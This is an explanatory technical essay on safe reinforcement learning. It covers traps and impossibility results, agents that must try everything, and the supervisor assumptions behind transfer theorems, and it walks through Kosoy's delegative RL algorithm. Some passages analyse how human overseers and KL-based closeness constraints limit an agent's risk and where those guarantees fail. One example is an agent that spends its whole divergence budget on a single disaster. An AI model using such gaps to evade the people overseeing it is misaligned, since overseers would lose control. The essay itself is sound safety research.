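# Assuming a Safe Supervisor: What Safe Learning Takes for Granted About Its Teachers

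## Why a learning agent may need a supervisor

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions. The agent observes its situation, acts, receives a number called a reward, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. It usually starts without knowing how its surroundings respond to its actions, and the most direct way to find out what an action does is to take it. Safe reinforcement learning studies settings where trying actions is dangerous because some of them cause a catastrophe, an error that nothing later can repair. Much of the theory gives the agent a supervisor it may consult or copy, such as a surgeon beside a surgical robot or a driver in an automated car. The safety proofs rest on an assumption about how the supervisor behaves. The reason for bringing in a supervisor is a short impossibility argument,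 which needs a few definitions.

The usual model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward for each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An agent can learn while following a fixed policy, because the policy can depend on everything the agent has seen so far and therefore prescribe different actions after different experience.

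Regret measures how well an agent learns by the value it loses compared with a stated benchmark, usually the best policy for an environment the agent does not know. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give the example of a gambling machine with two levers, where one lever gives a unit of reward two times in three and the other one time in three. The agent loses a third of a unit on average each time it pulls the worse lever, so if it does this thirty times before settling on the better one, its regret is ten, whether it plays a thousand rounds or a million. Theorists count a class of environments as learnable when some algorithm has sublinear regret in all of them, which means its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds and its loss per round shrinks towards zero.

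### Two environments that defeat every algorithm

The gambler can afford its experiments because each has a small, fixed price. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a pair of tiny environments in which a single experiment can lose all future reward. In the first, the agent starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. Action a keeps it there, while action b moves it permanently to a state that gives 0 per step. The second environment is the same with a and b exchanged. The agent knows that it is in one of the two, but not which.

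The state that gives no reward is a trap because no later action can recover the long-run value lost by entering it. Kosoy's formal definition compares the best value attainable after each action as the agent's planning horizon grows without limit. An action enters a trap if its value remains below that of the best action even in that limit. A single bad lever pull does not enter a trap, since its effect on the average reward vanishes as the horizon grows.

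Suppose the agent runs for T steps and its first action is a with probability p. In the first environment, it picks b with probability 1 − p and then gets a reward of 1 for the first step and nothing for the remaining T − 1, so its expected regret is at least (1 − p)(T − 1). In the second environment, the same reasoning gives at least p(T − 1). These bounds add up to T − 1 for any p, so at least one of them is at least (T − 1)/2. The agent minimizes its worst-case expected regret by choosing with a fair coin, and it still loses about half of all attainable reward on average. Every algorithm therefore has regret linear in T in at least one of the two environments.

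More computing power would not change this, because before its first action the agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the two environments. That action reveals which environment it is in. If the action was safe, the agent can repeat it forever, but if it was unsafe, the agent has learned this too late to avoid the harm.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point as Kosoy with its "Heaven or Hell" problem. From the starting state, one action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, with nothing to indicate which is which. A real machine can often do nothing, but adding a third action that only waits does not solve the problem. An agent that waits avoids Hell but also gives up Heaven at every step, so its regret against the best policy is again linear. So the agent cannot guarantee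 both safety and usefulness. It can be safe without being useful if it has a harmless action and knows that the action is harmless.

As early as 2008, Ryabko and Hutter's *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* traced the difficulty of active learning to traps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the same reason that sublinear regret cannot be achieved in general environments. Every positive result therefore makes an extra assumption, and Plaut and colleagues sort these assumptions into three kinds: all errors are recoverable, the agent has prior knowledge, or it can get outside help.

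### Assuming that errors are recoverable

The most common approach is to assume that there are no traps. In a communicating Markov decision process, the agent can get from any state to any other under a suitable policy. Regret bounds for such processes typically depend on the diameter, which is the time the agent needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) cites a lower bound on regret that grows with the square root of the diameter. The diameter becomes infinite if the process has even one inescapable state.

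Ryabko and Hutter looked for the weakest assumption of this kind that still permits learning. They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, the best long-run average reward is still attainable. Learning also requires recovery to be fast. After k steps of arbitrary behaviour, the agent must be able to return to the optimal level while losing an amount of reward that grows more slowly than k. Otherwise a single late experiment could take so long to recover from that it lowered the average by a fixed fraction, and the agent can never be sure that it has run its last experiment. With recoverability alone, a policy can still come close to the best average infinitely often, but it need not stay there. Leike and colleagues likewise prove sublinear regret for their agent only under a recoverability assumption, which they call unavoidable.

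Another form of the assumption divides time into episodes and returns the agent to the starting state after each one, so a crash affects only one episode. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that actions also have no permanent effect in standard online learning, where a learner answers a stream of questions and then sees the right answers.

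All this suits games and good simulators, but not a spacecraft or an operating theatre, unless a simulation captures every detail that matters. Cohen and colleagues compare the assumption that the world has no traps with the assumption that noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm that assumes bell-curve noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one that assumes a world without traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has them. Kosoy observes that algorithms with good episodic guarantees over broad classes of environments end up entering every trap they encounter.

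### Agents that try everything

Lowering the standard is a less obvious way to assume recoverability. A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of some class, the gap between the best value attainable from the agent's present position and the value of what the agent actually does shrinks to zero. The comparison starts from the agent's present position, so in Kosoy's first environment, an agent that takes action b and then stays in the trap meets the standard from the second step on, when even the best policy earns nothing. *AIXIjs* (2017) recommends taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt" for this reason.

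Ryabko and Hutter's proposal for environments that are not recoverable has a similar problem. Their benchmark is the worst-case optimal value, which is found by taking the best value still attainable after each possible history and choosing the lowest. For Kosoy's pair this is zero, and an agent in the trap meets that benchmark.

Asymptotic optimality overlooks traps, and Cohen and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, even a careful agent cannot meet this standard while avoiding them. They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Suppose such an agent carried out some course of action from a recurring kind of situation exactly n times and never again. Consider a second environment that behaves just like the real one until the agent carries out that course of action once more, then gives the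 maximum reward forever. The agent never sees anything that distinguishes the two environments. But in the second, it passes up this reward each time the situation recurs, so it is not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption. The agent must therefore execute every computable course of action, for any finite number of steps, infinitely often from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

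Suppose a course of action stays available and causes some event with probability at least ε each time it is tried. The chance that the event has not happened after n separate trials is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one per cent, this bound falls below one per cent after 500 trials. So, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible. For the event "the agent gets destroyed", Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that can no longer bring about its own destruction must have lost much of its power to act. They deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined because the theorem holds for every definition.

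The proof assumes No Heaven, the condition that the real environment does not itself offer rewards that approach the maximum forever. If it did, the agent could stop exploring at no loss. A slightly weaker version covers agents that are optimal only on average over time, and the best-known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even where No Heaven fails.

The theorem depends on the requirement that the agent do well in every computable environment, including contrived ones where jumping from a roof for the hundredth time leads to paradise. A designer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by excluding those environments, but that requires knowing what the real environment is like, which is the second kind of assumption.

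### Knowing in advance, or asking

Prior knowledge can be very explicit. Some work on constrained Markov decision processes, where the agent must maximise reward within safety limits, assumes that the agent knows from the outset exactly which actions break the limits. Other work gives the agent a complete safe policy to start from, together with periodic resets. Such knowledge removes the impossibility (in Kosoy's example, one true sentence about action b would be enough), but somebody has to supply it. Kosoy argues that for any task a person can do, the knowledge already exists. It is difficult to get into the machine because it is complex, partly intuitive and hard to specify mathematically.

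A Bayesian agent represents its prior knowledge as a probability for each hypothesis about the environment, and updates these probabilities as it learns. Its guarantees generally require realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among its hypotheses. (The term also applies to a supervisor when the agent has hypotheses about the supervisor's policy.) However, realizability is not enough for safety. In Kosoy's example, an agent with 90 per cent confidence in the first environment takes action a, which is fine there but ruinous in the second, even though its hypotheses include both environments.

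Such an agent does not try everything. Cohen and colleagues describe a case where one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts out with even odds that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it, so the agent explores. After a failure at step 100, another try is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent gives up for good, even if the action would have started giving 1 at step 101. Giving up may well be wise in a dangerous world, but *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) notes that whether an agent's prior keeps it out of traps or leads it into them depends on the prior. The paper concludes that an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own in fully general environments.

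The remaining option is to ask for help. In a query, the agent asks the supervisor to choose or show the action. When the supervisor's choice takes effect directly, the query is called delegation. In Kosoy's example, one query is enough. The supervisor shows action a, the agent does a from then on, and its regret is zero if a is the safe action. Kosoy proves a regret bound for agents that occasionally delegate to an advisor who avoids traps, and Plaut and colleagues prove one for agents that query a fallible mentor less and less often.

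Asking for help takes up the supervisor's time. It may also lower the standard for judging the agent, as when Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor rather than the best policy. An agent meant to become self-sufficient also needs a way to tell when to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that, without further assumptions, any algorithm either keeps querying the mentor at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor could avoid catastrophe with certainty.

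A more basic problem is that the agent may know nothing about its supervisor. Suppose that in Kosoy's example the agent asks for help and the supervisor shows b. If the supervisor never enters traps, this is the second environment and b is safe. If the supervisor does enter traps, this could equally be the first. An agent with no information about its supervisor cannot tell these possibilities apart before it acts, so by the earlier calculation it still loses at least (T − 1)/2 in one of them. Asking for help therefore removes the impossibility only if the agent can assume something about the supervisor. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about their mentor. The designers must be able to trust the mentor not to cause whatever harm they fear from reckless exploration, since otherwise there would be no point in handing exploration over.

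## What can be assumed about a supervisor

An agent can know its supervisor's policy, or it can know only that the policy has a certain property, such as never entering a trap. Neither kind of knowledge implies the other. In Kosoy's pair of environments, an agent that knows its supervisor always takes action a still cannot tell whether that policy is safe, because that depends on which environment is real. An agent that knows only that its supervisor avoids traps cannot predict what the supervisor will do, but it can ask once and then act safely forever. Because safety depends on the environment as well as the policy, Kosoy defines a sane advisor relative to a given Markov decision process, as one that avoids traps and has some minimum chance of acting optimally.

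Most theorems need the supervisor's policy to have a certain property, but don't need the learner to know the policy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, point out that the programmers probably do not know the demonstrator's policy, since otherwise they would not need imitation learning. Their toy example is a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. For each booking she settles four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She goes by intuition and could not write down the probabilities behind her choices, so the imitator starts with about half a million candidate policies for her. The property that matters to the agency is that clients hardly ever leave while she makes the choices. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) also uses demonstrations from a "fixed unknown expert policy" and assumes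 that a smoothed version of it belongs to a given set of candidates. The catastrophe-avoiding agent of Plaut and colleagues is given a set of policies that includes the mentor's, but is not told which one it is.

Methods that hold an agent close to its supervisor are an exception, because they need the policy itself to measure the distance from it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a policy that the designers trust to avoid particular bad outcomes, though not in every sense, and an agent that has only a learned model of that policy. Suppose the supervisor never takes action b, but there is too little data to rule b out, so the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The model is a good approximation, but an agent that copies it exactly takes b about once in a thousand steps. So the supervisor can have a property that even a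 good model of it lacks.

### Six candidate properties

In the following definitions, Q(s, a) is the best long-run value attainable after action a in state s, on a scale from 0 to 1.

- An optimal supervisor takes only actions with the highest Q in the present state. In Kosoy's version, the action must be best for every discount factor close enough to 1, so that it is best for all sufficiently long-term planning.
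- A soft-maximising supervisor takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). This is a common model of fallible choice. The number β measures reliability: at 0 the supervisor chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches an optimal one.
- A supervisor never takes a trap action if, in every state, it gives probability zero to every action that enters a trap.
- A supervisor causes an event E with probability at most δ if that bound holds when it acts alone from a stated starting point for a stated time.
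- A supervisor has a known average performance if the designers know a figure v such that its expected reward per step, over a stated period, is at least v.
- A supervisor belongs to the agent's hypothesis class if its policy is among those the agent considers. A Bayesian agent must also give it a prior probability above zero.

Only some of these assumptions can be ranked by strength. An optimal supervisor never takes a trap action, since an action that is best for every discount factor near 1 is also best in the limit. If a supervisor never takes a trap action, then one particular event, "the supervisor chooses a trap action", has probability zero. The reverse does not follow, because a bound on an event covers only the situations that the supervisor reaches by its own actions, whereas Kosoy's definition covers every state.

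Avoiding traps also does not limit the probability of other events. If the safest option in an emergency operation carries a ten per cent risk of death, choosing it is not a trap action, because no better option is available. Even an optimal surgeon therefore loses one such patient in ten.

A soft-maximising supervisor gives every action some probability, including trap actions. If a trap action's Q-value is Δ below the best action's, the supervisor takes it with probability at most exp(−βΔ) per step, so the risk over T steps is at most T·exp(−βΔ). With Δ = 1 and a thousand steps, a β of about 11.5 keeps the risk below one per cent. But if β is fixed and the trap action stays available, the supervisor will almost surely take it eventually. Soft maximisation can therefore bound the risk only for a limited period, which falls short of the absolute property.

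A small example shows the remaining differences. An operator runs a machine and chooses one of four actions each hour. Running it cleanly earns 1. Running it dirtily also earns 1 but releases waste, which does not affect the reward. Idling earns 0 and does no harm. Forcing the machine wrecks it, and then every hour earns 0. Let E be a release of waste within the first 1,000 hours, let δ be one per cent, and let v be 0.9 over the same period. The agent's hypothesis class contains only operators who take the same action every hour.

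| Operator | Optimal | Soft-maximising | Never takes a trap action | Causes E with probability at most 1% | Average of at least 0.9 | In the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always runs it dirtily | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Alternates between clean and dirty | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Always idles | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Always forces it | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
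| Runs it cleanly for 950 hours, then forces it | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Soft-maximises with β = 10 | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

For any two columns, some operator has one property and lacks the other, and usually another operator has the second and lacks the first. The exceptions are that no optimal operator takes a trap action, and that here no optimal operator falls below the average, because the designers know that the best attainable average is 1. If they did not know the best attainable average, they could not infer what a supervisor earns from knowing that it is optimal.

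The operator who wrecks the machine after 950 hours has an average performance of 0.95. Average performance is a poor guide to traps because an irreparable loss near the end of the period hardly lowers it. The soft-maximising operator (here with a discount factor of 0.99) idles nearly a third of the time, since one idle hour makes little difference to long-run value. Each hour, this operator has about a one in 64,000 chance of wrecking the machine.

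Membership of the hypothesis class is a different sort of property because it relates the supervisor to the agent rather than to the world. The operator who always forces the machine is in the class. Plaut and colleagues note that realizability implies nothing about how much reward the mentor's policy will earn. A larger class makes the assumption easier to satisfy, and Cohen and colleagues allow the imitator's class to contain every policy computable in linear time, including many reckless ones.

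### Knowing, recognising and explaining

A supervisor may know one safe action in the present situation, recognise every unsafe action, or be able to explain which actions are safe. A guide who has always crossed a bog by the same path knows a safe next step but may not know which other steps would sink her. Another guide can tell by looking whether any patch of ground will bear her weight, but cannot state a rule that a stranger could apply. Someone who can recognise every unsafe action can also find a safe one, if one exists and there is time to check the options. A complete explanation would give both kinds of knowledge to anyone able to follow it.

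A mentor who takes over needs only to know a safe action wherever the agent hands over control. Her ignorance about actions she never takes does no harm while she is in control. Ebtekar and Cohen present this as an advantage of their design, since their mentors need not recognise every catastrophic action. An overseer who blocks actions needs to know more. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a human watches every action the agent proposes and replaces the catastrophic ones with safe ones. This overseer has to know safe substitutes and also has to recognise every unsafe action proposed, because the agent will carry out any that she misses.

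A supervisor can recognise danger much more easily when the catastrophe can still be averted at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues call such catastrophes locally avoidable. In the video game Pong, an agent about to move its paddle into a forbidden zone can turn back, so a supervisor who sees this coming needs no skill at the game. But the decisive error behind a lost point may lie hundreds of frames earlier. To block that error, the supervisor would have to understand the game well enough to see where a harmless-looking move leads.

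Explaining which actions are dangerous is even harder. Saunders and colleagues observe that a hand-written program for recognising and preventing dangerous actions does not scale to complex domains where accidents are diverse, so they do not formally define "catastrophe". They call an action catastrophic if the overseer considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. The overseer's decisions to block actions are the only specification the system gets.

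Some methods depend more on the supervisor recognising trouble than on knowing how to correct it. *RLIF* (2023) derives its reward from an expert's decisions about when to intervene, and does not rely strongly on the expert being optimal. A driver who grabs the wheel gives useful information even if she then steers clumsily. *UniIntervene++* (2026) finds that most systems leave the human to monitor the agent, decide when to intervene and choose the corrective action. Its own system gives the last two tasks to a learned intervention agent and keeps human takeover as a backstop.

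A mentor who waits for the agent to ask for help does not have to monitor for danger. The agent must instead notice danger itself by recognising when a situation is unfamiliar, so more depends on its rule for deciding when to ask.

### The two-premise argument

Most safety arguments about learning from a supervisor have the same form, although few papers set it out:

- Transfer theorem: P(agent causes E) ≤ f(P(supervisor causes E)).
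- Supervisor premise: P(supervisor causes E) ≤ δ.
- Conclusion: P(agent causes E) ≤ f(δ).

The function f must never decrease as its argument grows, since otherwise a safer supervisor could permit a more dangerous agent. Both premises must also refer to the same event, environment and period. The transfer theorem holds for reckless supervisors as well as careful ones. No proof about the agent can establish the supervisor premise, because that premise is a claim about the world.

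The strength of the conclusion depends on f. In the catastrophe-avoidance model of Plaut and colleagues, regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, so the agent's expected risk is the mentor's risk plus the regret. That gives f(δ) = δ + r, where r is the regret. Under their assumptions, r shrinks to zero as the time horizon grows, so f(δ) approaches δ, which is about the best bound a transfer theorem can give.

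Staying close to a trusted policy gives a much weaker f. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average amount of evidence an observer would gather, while the agent acts, that the agent and not the supervisor was acting. Suppose this divergence, taken over whole histories, is at most κ, and that the agent causes E with probability p and the supervisor with probability δ. Whether E happens is part of the observer's evidence, so

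p ln(p/δ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − δ)) ≤ κ.

The left side is at least p ln(1/δ) − ln 2, so p ≤ (κ + ln 2)/ln(1/δ). With κ = 1 and a supervisor who causes E once in a billion runs, the bound on p is about 8 per cent. Solving the inequality exactly lowers it only to about 6 per cent. The agent may use all of its permitted divergence on a single disaster, so δ must be extremely small to offer much protection.

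The bound in the transfer theorem of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also depends on a logarithm. Over a fixed number of steps, it eventually falls in proportion to 1/(ln(1/δ))³, so halving it takes about a quarter more zeros after the decimal point in δ. The bound covers only runs in which the imitator never drops the demonstrator's true policy from its candidates. The other runs have a total probability of at most α/w, where w is the true policy's prior probability and α is the imitator's threshold for dropping a candidate. If α is a thousandth of w, the guaranteed limit on the agent's risk cannot fall below 0.1 per cent, however safe the demonstrator is.

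The designers may have more to check than the supervisor premise, because the transfer theorem also has conditions, and some of them are claims about the world. It requires realizability, which Cohen and colleagues concede is infeasible in many contexts because a computational model never matches a real demonstrator exactly. It also requires the setting to be fair, meaning that an action has the same effect whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. This condition fails if, for example, a client would leave on learning that a machine had picked the restaurant.

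Kosoy's theorem does not divide into these two steps. It assumes that the advisor avoids traps, and the proof uses that assumption to draw conclusions about the environment.

### Evidence and boundary

The supervisor premise supplies a number to put into f in the two-premise argument, but serves as evidence in Kosoy's proof. Each of the agent's hypotheses pairs a possible environment with an advisor policy that is sane in that environment. Before taking an action, the agent checks that the advisor would take it with nonzero probability under every hypothesis the agent has not discarded. If so, the action is safe in every environment the agent still considers possible. The agent can take an action it has never seen the advisor take in that state, as long as it is confident enough that the advisor could. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that what the mentor does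 in one state is nearly as good in a similar state. This assumption also lets the agent use a demonstration as evidence about a state where it has not asked the mentor.

Evidence of this kind requires that the supervisor never take an unsafe action, whereas the two-premise argument can work with a probability. Suppose a supervisor takes an unsafe action once in a thousand steps, and the action does harm only some of the time. Over a short period, this supervisor may easily satisfy a bound with a small δ. But an agent that sees the lapse and treats it as proof that the action is safe may repeat the action at every opportunity.

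The premise can also serve as a boundary, so that the agent does nothing of a kind that the supervisor never did. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, with suitable settings, the reward-maximising part of their agent will not bring about any event that a short enough program can recognise until one of the mentors has done so. If the event is a catastrophe, and the mentors would never complete the sequence of actions that leads to it, the agent will not complete it either.

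An agent can respect such a boundary without knowing whether the event is good or bad, so the designers do not have to list catastrophes in advance. However, the agent also avoids harmless novelties. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent may be unable to reach an outcome that requires more skill than any mentor has. When the premise serves as evidence instead, an action the supervisor has not shown may still turn out to be safe.

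### A surgeon and a robot

The definitions differ in practice when the agent creates situations that its supervisor would never have created. Suppose a surgeon, in her own operating theatre, seriously injures a patient by mistake in at most one operation in a thousand. A robot learns from her and hands control to her when it is unsure. It makes errors that no human hand makes and that she has never seen, such as puncturing a vessel from an angle her instruments cannot reach.

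Her record supports a bound of δ = one in a thousand on the probability of "serious injury by mistake" in operations she carries out from the first cut. It also gives evidence of her average performance in those operations. It does not show that she is optimal or that she never takes a trap action, because those properties cover every state, including states that only the robot produces. Realizability is also in doubt, because the robot's hypotheses must include what she would do in situations she has never met, which she may not know herself.

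Her abilities also depend on the situation. She knows a safe next step in her own operations, but she may not know one after the robot's puncture, which is when it hands over to her. Her task would be harder if she oversaw the robot and blocked its actions, because she would have to recognise the dangerous movement before the robot made it.

Whether she satisfies the supervisor premise therefore depends on the theorem. The imitation theorem of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda compares the imitator's run with one in which the demonstrator acts the whole time, so her record in her own theatre is the right evidence, and she satisfies the premise. But a risk of one in a thousand is far too high for their bound to be useful. For an operation of a hundred steps, the bound is above 1 even with only two possible actions and the most favourable settings. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound then rules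 nothing out.

In the catastrophe-avoidance model of Plaut and colleagues, f is much better but the premise is harder to satisfy. The model measures the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe on the inputs that the agent faces, so the surgeon would have to be safe in the middle of the robot's operations. Kosoy's theorem requires sanity in every state. Interactive imitation learning, the practical relative of these methods, creates the same difficulty by design. DAgger, a standard algorithm that *UniIntervene++* describes, queries the expert about what to do in states that the learner's own behaviour has produced. Ebtekar and Cohen need mentors who never cause the bad event, even when taking over after other policies have acted, and leave open how feasible that is.

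## An advisor that never enters traps

Kosoy's theorem demands perfect caution from the advisor but very little skill. Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane for a given Markov decision process, where ε is a number between 0 and 1, if she meets two conditions in every state:

- She gives probability zero to every action that enters a trap.
- She gives probability greater than ε to at least one action that is optimal for all sufficiently long-term planning.

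An ε-sane advisor must never enter a trap, so one who does so even once in a billion steps is not ε-sane for any ε. The condition on optimal actions is looser. With ε at 0.01, she may choose suboptimal actions in 98 rounds out of 100, as long as none of them reduces long-run value.

Copying such an advisor can be nearly useless. Suppose a gambling machine has ten levers, of which one pays 1 per pull and the others pay nothing. No lever does lasting harm, so an advisor who pulls levers at random is ε-sane for every ε below 0.1. She earns 0.1 per round on average, as does an agent that always delegates to her. Kosoy uses a case of this kind to show that always delegating may not achieve a meaningful regret bound. The agent can do better by learning from the advisor which actions are safe and from the rewards which of those actions is best.

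For this to work, the advisor must sometimes take the best action. If the "Heaven or Hell" problem had an extra action that only waits, an advisor who always waited would never enter a trap, because Heaven would stay within reach. But the agent would learn nothing from her about which of the other two actions leads there. Requiring her to sometimes take the best action rules out such an advisor. It also lets the agent learn from what the advisor doesn't do. If a hypothesis implies that she takes a certain action with probability above 0.1, then under that hypothesis the chance that she avoids it on 44 separate occasions is below one per cent. So either she soon takes the action or the hypothesis becomes less credible.

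### The algorithm

Kosoy calls this setting delegative reinforcement learning. In each round, the agent either acts directly or delegates, and when it delegates it sees both the advisor's action and the resulting state. It starts with N hypotheses, each pairing an environment with an advisor who is ε-sane in that environment, and gives each hypothesis the probability 1/N. The reward for each state is the same under all of them. The agent divides time into intervals of T rounds and proceeds as follows:

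1. At the start of an interval, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities. It adopts a policy that is optimal if that hypothesis is true, using only actions that the hypothetical advisor takes with probability above ε.
2. In each round, it checks the action it intends to take against every surviving hypothesis. If the advisor would never take that action under one of them, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts.
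3. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's action.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η, and rescales the rest.
5. If it has discarded the hypothesis it was following, it spends the rest of the interval on any action that passes the check, and delegates when there is none.

The random choice in step 1 is called posterior sampling. It makes the agent try plans that are optimal under hypotheses it still finds plausible. The agent keeps the same hypothesis for a whole interval, which gives a plan time to produce results.

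The check in step 2 is strict because a single contrary hypothesis forces the agent to delegate. Without step 4, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a trillion could keep it delegating for a very long time. Discarding such hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks.

As long as the true hypothesis survives, the agent cannot enter a trap, because it does only what the real advisor might do. But the agent might discard the true hypothesis. Kosoy bounds the probability of this, averaged over the hypotheses, by η(N − 1). With ten hypotheses and η at 0.001, the bound is 0.9 per cent, though the probability could be up to ten times that if one particular hypothesis is true.

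The check also requires hypotheses that rule out some advisor actions entirely. A neural network that predicts actions in the usual way gives every action some positive probability. If the agent's hypotheses about the advisor did the same, every action would pass the check and the agent would never delegate. Such hypotheses would also contradict the assumption that the advisor is sane wherever a trap action is available. So some of the safety knowledge must be in the hypotheses before learning starts.

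### The two environments again

In one of Kosoy's two environments, action a is safe and action b enters a trap, and in the other the actions are swapped. The agent gives each environment a probability of one half. A sane advisor must take the trap action with probability zero, so in the starting state she always takes the safe one.

Suppose a is in fact safe. If the agent samples the hypothesis that b is safe, it intends to take b. But the advisor would never take b under the other hypothesis, so the agent delegates. If the agent samples the hypothesis that a is safe, it intends to take a and delegates for the same reason. Either way the advisor takes a, which rules out the hypothesis that b is safe, so the agent learns which action is safe from a single delegation and loses nothing by delegating.

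This advisor is perfect, so the agent cannot outperform her. Now suppose there is a third action, idling, which earns nothing for one round and does no other harm, and that the advisor idles nine times in ten and otherwise takes the safe action. The agent learns nothing when she idles, because she is equally likely to idle under both hypotheses. It keeps delegating until she takes the safe action, which takes ten rounds on average. The agent therefore loses an average of nine rounds' worth of reward, however long it runs, while the advisor on her own would lose nine tenths of all reward.

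### The regret bound

Kosoy multiplies the reward n rounds ahead by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The agent then cares mainly about the next 1/(1 − γ) rounds, which is its planning horizon. Kosoy also scales regret to lie between 0 and 1, where 1 would mean losing the maximum reward in every round. With A actions, the regret averaged over the N hypotheses is at most

C · [ηN + t̄/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N/η) + ((1 − γ)T ln N/η²)(1/ε + A)].

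C is a constant that does not depend on the problem, and the terms correspond to different ways of losing reward:

- ηN covers the chance that the agent discards the true hypothesis.
- t̄/T covers the cost of starting each new plan from wherever the last one ended. The number t̄ measures roughly how many rounds' worth of reward a repairable mistake can cost, averaged over the hypotheses.
- The square root covers the reward lost while the agent follows hypotheses that turn out to be wrong.
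- The last term covers delegation. The proof treats an interval as a complete loss if the agent delegates even once in it.

Lowering η makes the agent less likely to discard the truth, and lengthening the interval T makes changes of plan rarer, but both increase the last two terms. If η shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all the terms shrink at the same rate, and the regret is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4). Without the scaling by 1 − γ, the total loss over the horizon grows as the horizon to the power 3/4, which is sublinear.

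The number of delegations grows only as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), because each one reduces the agent's uncertainty. Suppose the agent delegates because its hypotheses disagree about its intended action. Hypotheses with a total probability of at least η imply that the advisor takes the action with probability above ε, while others with a total probability of at least η imply that she never does, so her choice is informative. Kosoy shows that each delegation provides expected information of at least order ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is of order ln N/(ηε). With ten hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the exact formula gives an average of at most about 6,000 delegations, provided that the true hypothesis survives.

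The designers have to choose η and T for a particular horizon. If they kept η fixed and used the agent over ever longer horizons, the bound on its chance of discarding the truth would no longer shrink.

### What the constants imply

Kosoy's corollary bounds the regret for each hypothesis separately rather than on average. For γ close enough to 1, the regret is below C·Ξ·(1 − γ)^(1/4), where

Ξ = (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t̄ + 1))^(1/4).

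In a very small problem with 10 hypotheses, 10 actions, ε = 0.1 and t̄ = 1, Ξ is about 98. The theorem does not give a value for C, but if C is 1, the bound falls below 1 only when 1 − γ is near 10⁻⁸. Since regret cannot exceed 1, the bound is vacuous for any horizon much shorter than a hundred million rounds, or about three years at one action per second. Lowering the bound to 0.1 requires a horizon of about 10¹² rounds, or more than 30,000 years.

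By then the agent would rarely need the advisor. At a horizon of 10¹² rounds, the corollary implies about an 80 per cent chance that the agent delegates at most 5.6 million times in its whole existence, or fewer than six times per million rounds of the horizon.

The number of hypotheses has the largest effect on the horizon needed for a meaningful bound. Halving ε to 0.05 makes the horizon 1.5 times as long, while doubling the hypotheses to 20 makes it 83 times as long. With a million hypotheses, which is still few for describing something like an operating theatre, the horizon exceeds 10³⁸ rounds. The agent's ignorance therefore lengthens the horizon much more than the advisor's lack of skill does.

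None of this means the agent performs badly. It lost nothing in the two-environment example, even though the bound for short horizons is vacuous there too. The proof covers the worst case and makes generous allowances, such as counting a whole interval as lost because of one delegation. The theorem proves that learning is possible in the presence of traps, but it gives no usable safety figure for an actual machine.

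### From a near-optimal advisor to a sane one

Kosoy's first version of the idea, in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, required a much more capable advisor. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner does not see the reward and must infer it from someone's behaviour. Here the advisor knows both the environment and the reward, while the agent knows neither.

The advisor is approximately a soft maximiser. If an action loses Δ of the attainable value, she takes it at most exp(−βΔ) times as often as her most frequent action, where β is her reliability. The agent's regret tends to zero as the planning horizon t grows, provided that β grows faster than t^(2/3).

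The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two kinds of loss. The agent acts alone only if it expects to lose less than 1/(β·t^(1/3)). Over about t rounds, these losses add up to at most t^(2/3)/β. The agent also delegates about t^(2/3) times and loses up to about 1/β each time because the advisor is imperfect, so the losses from delegating have about the same bound. Both bounds vanish only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

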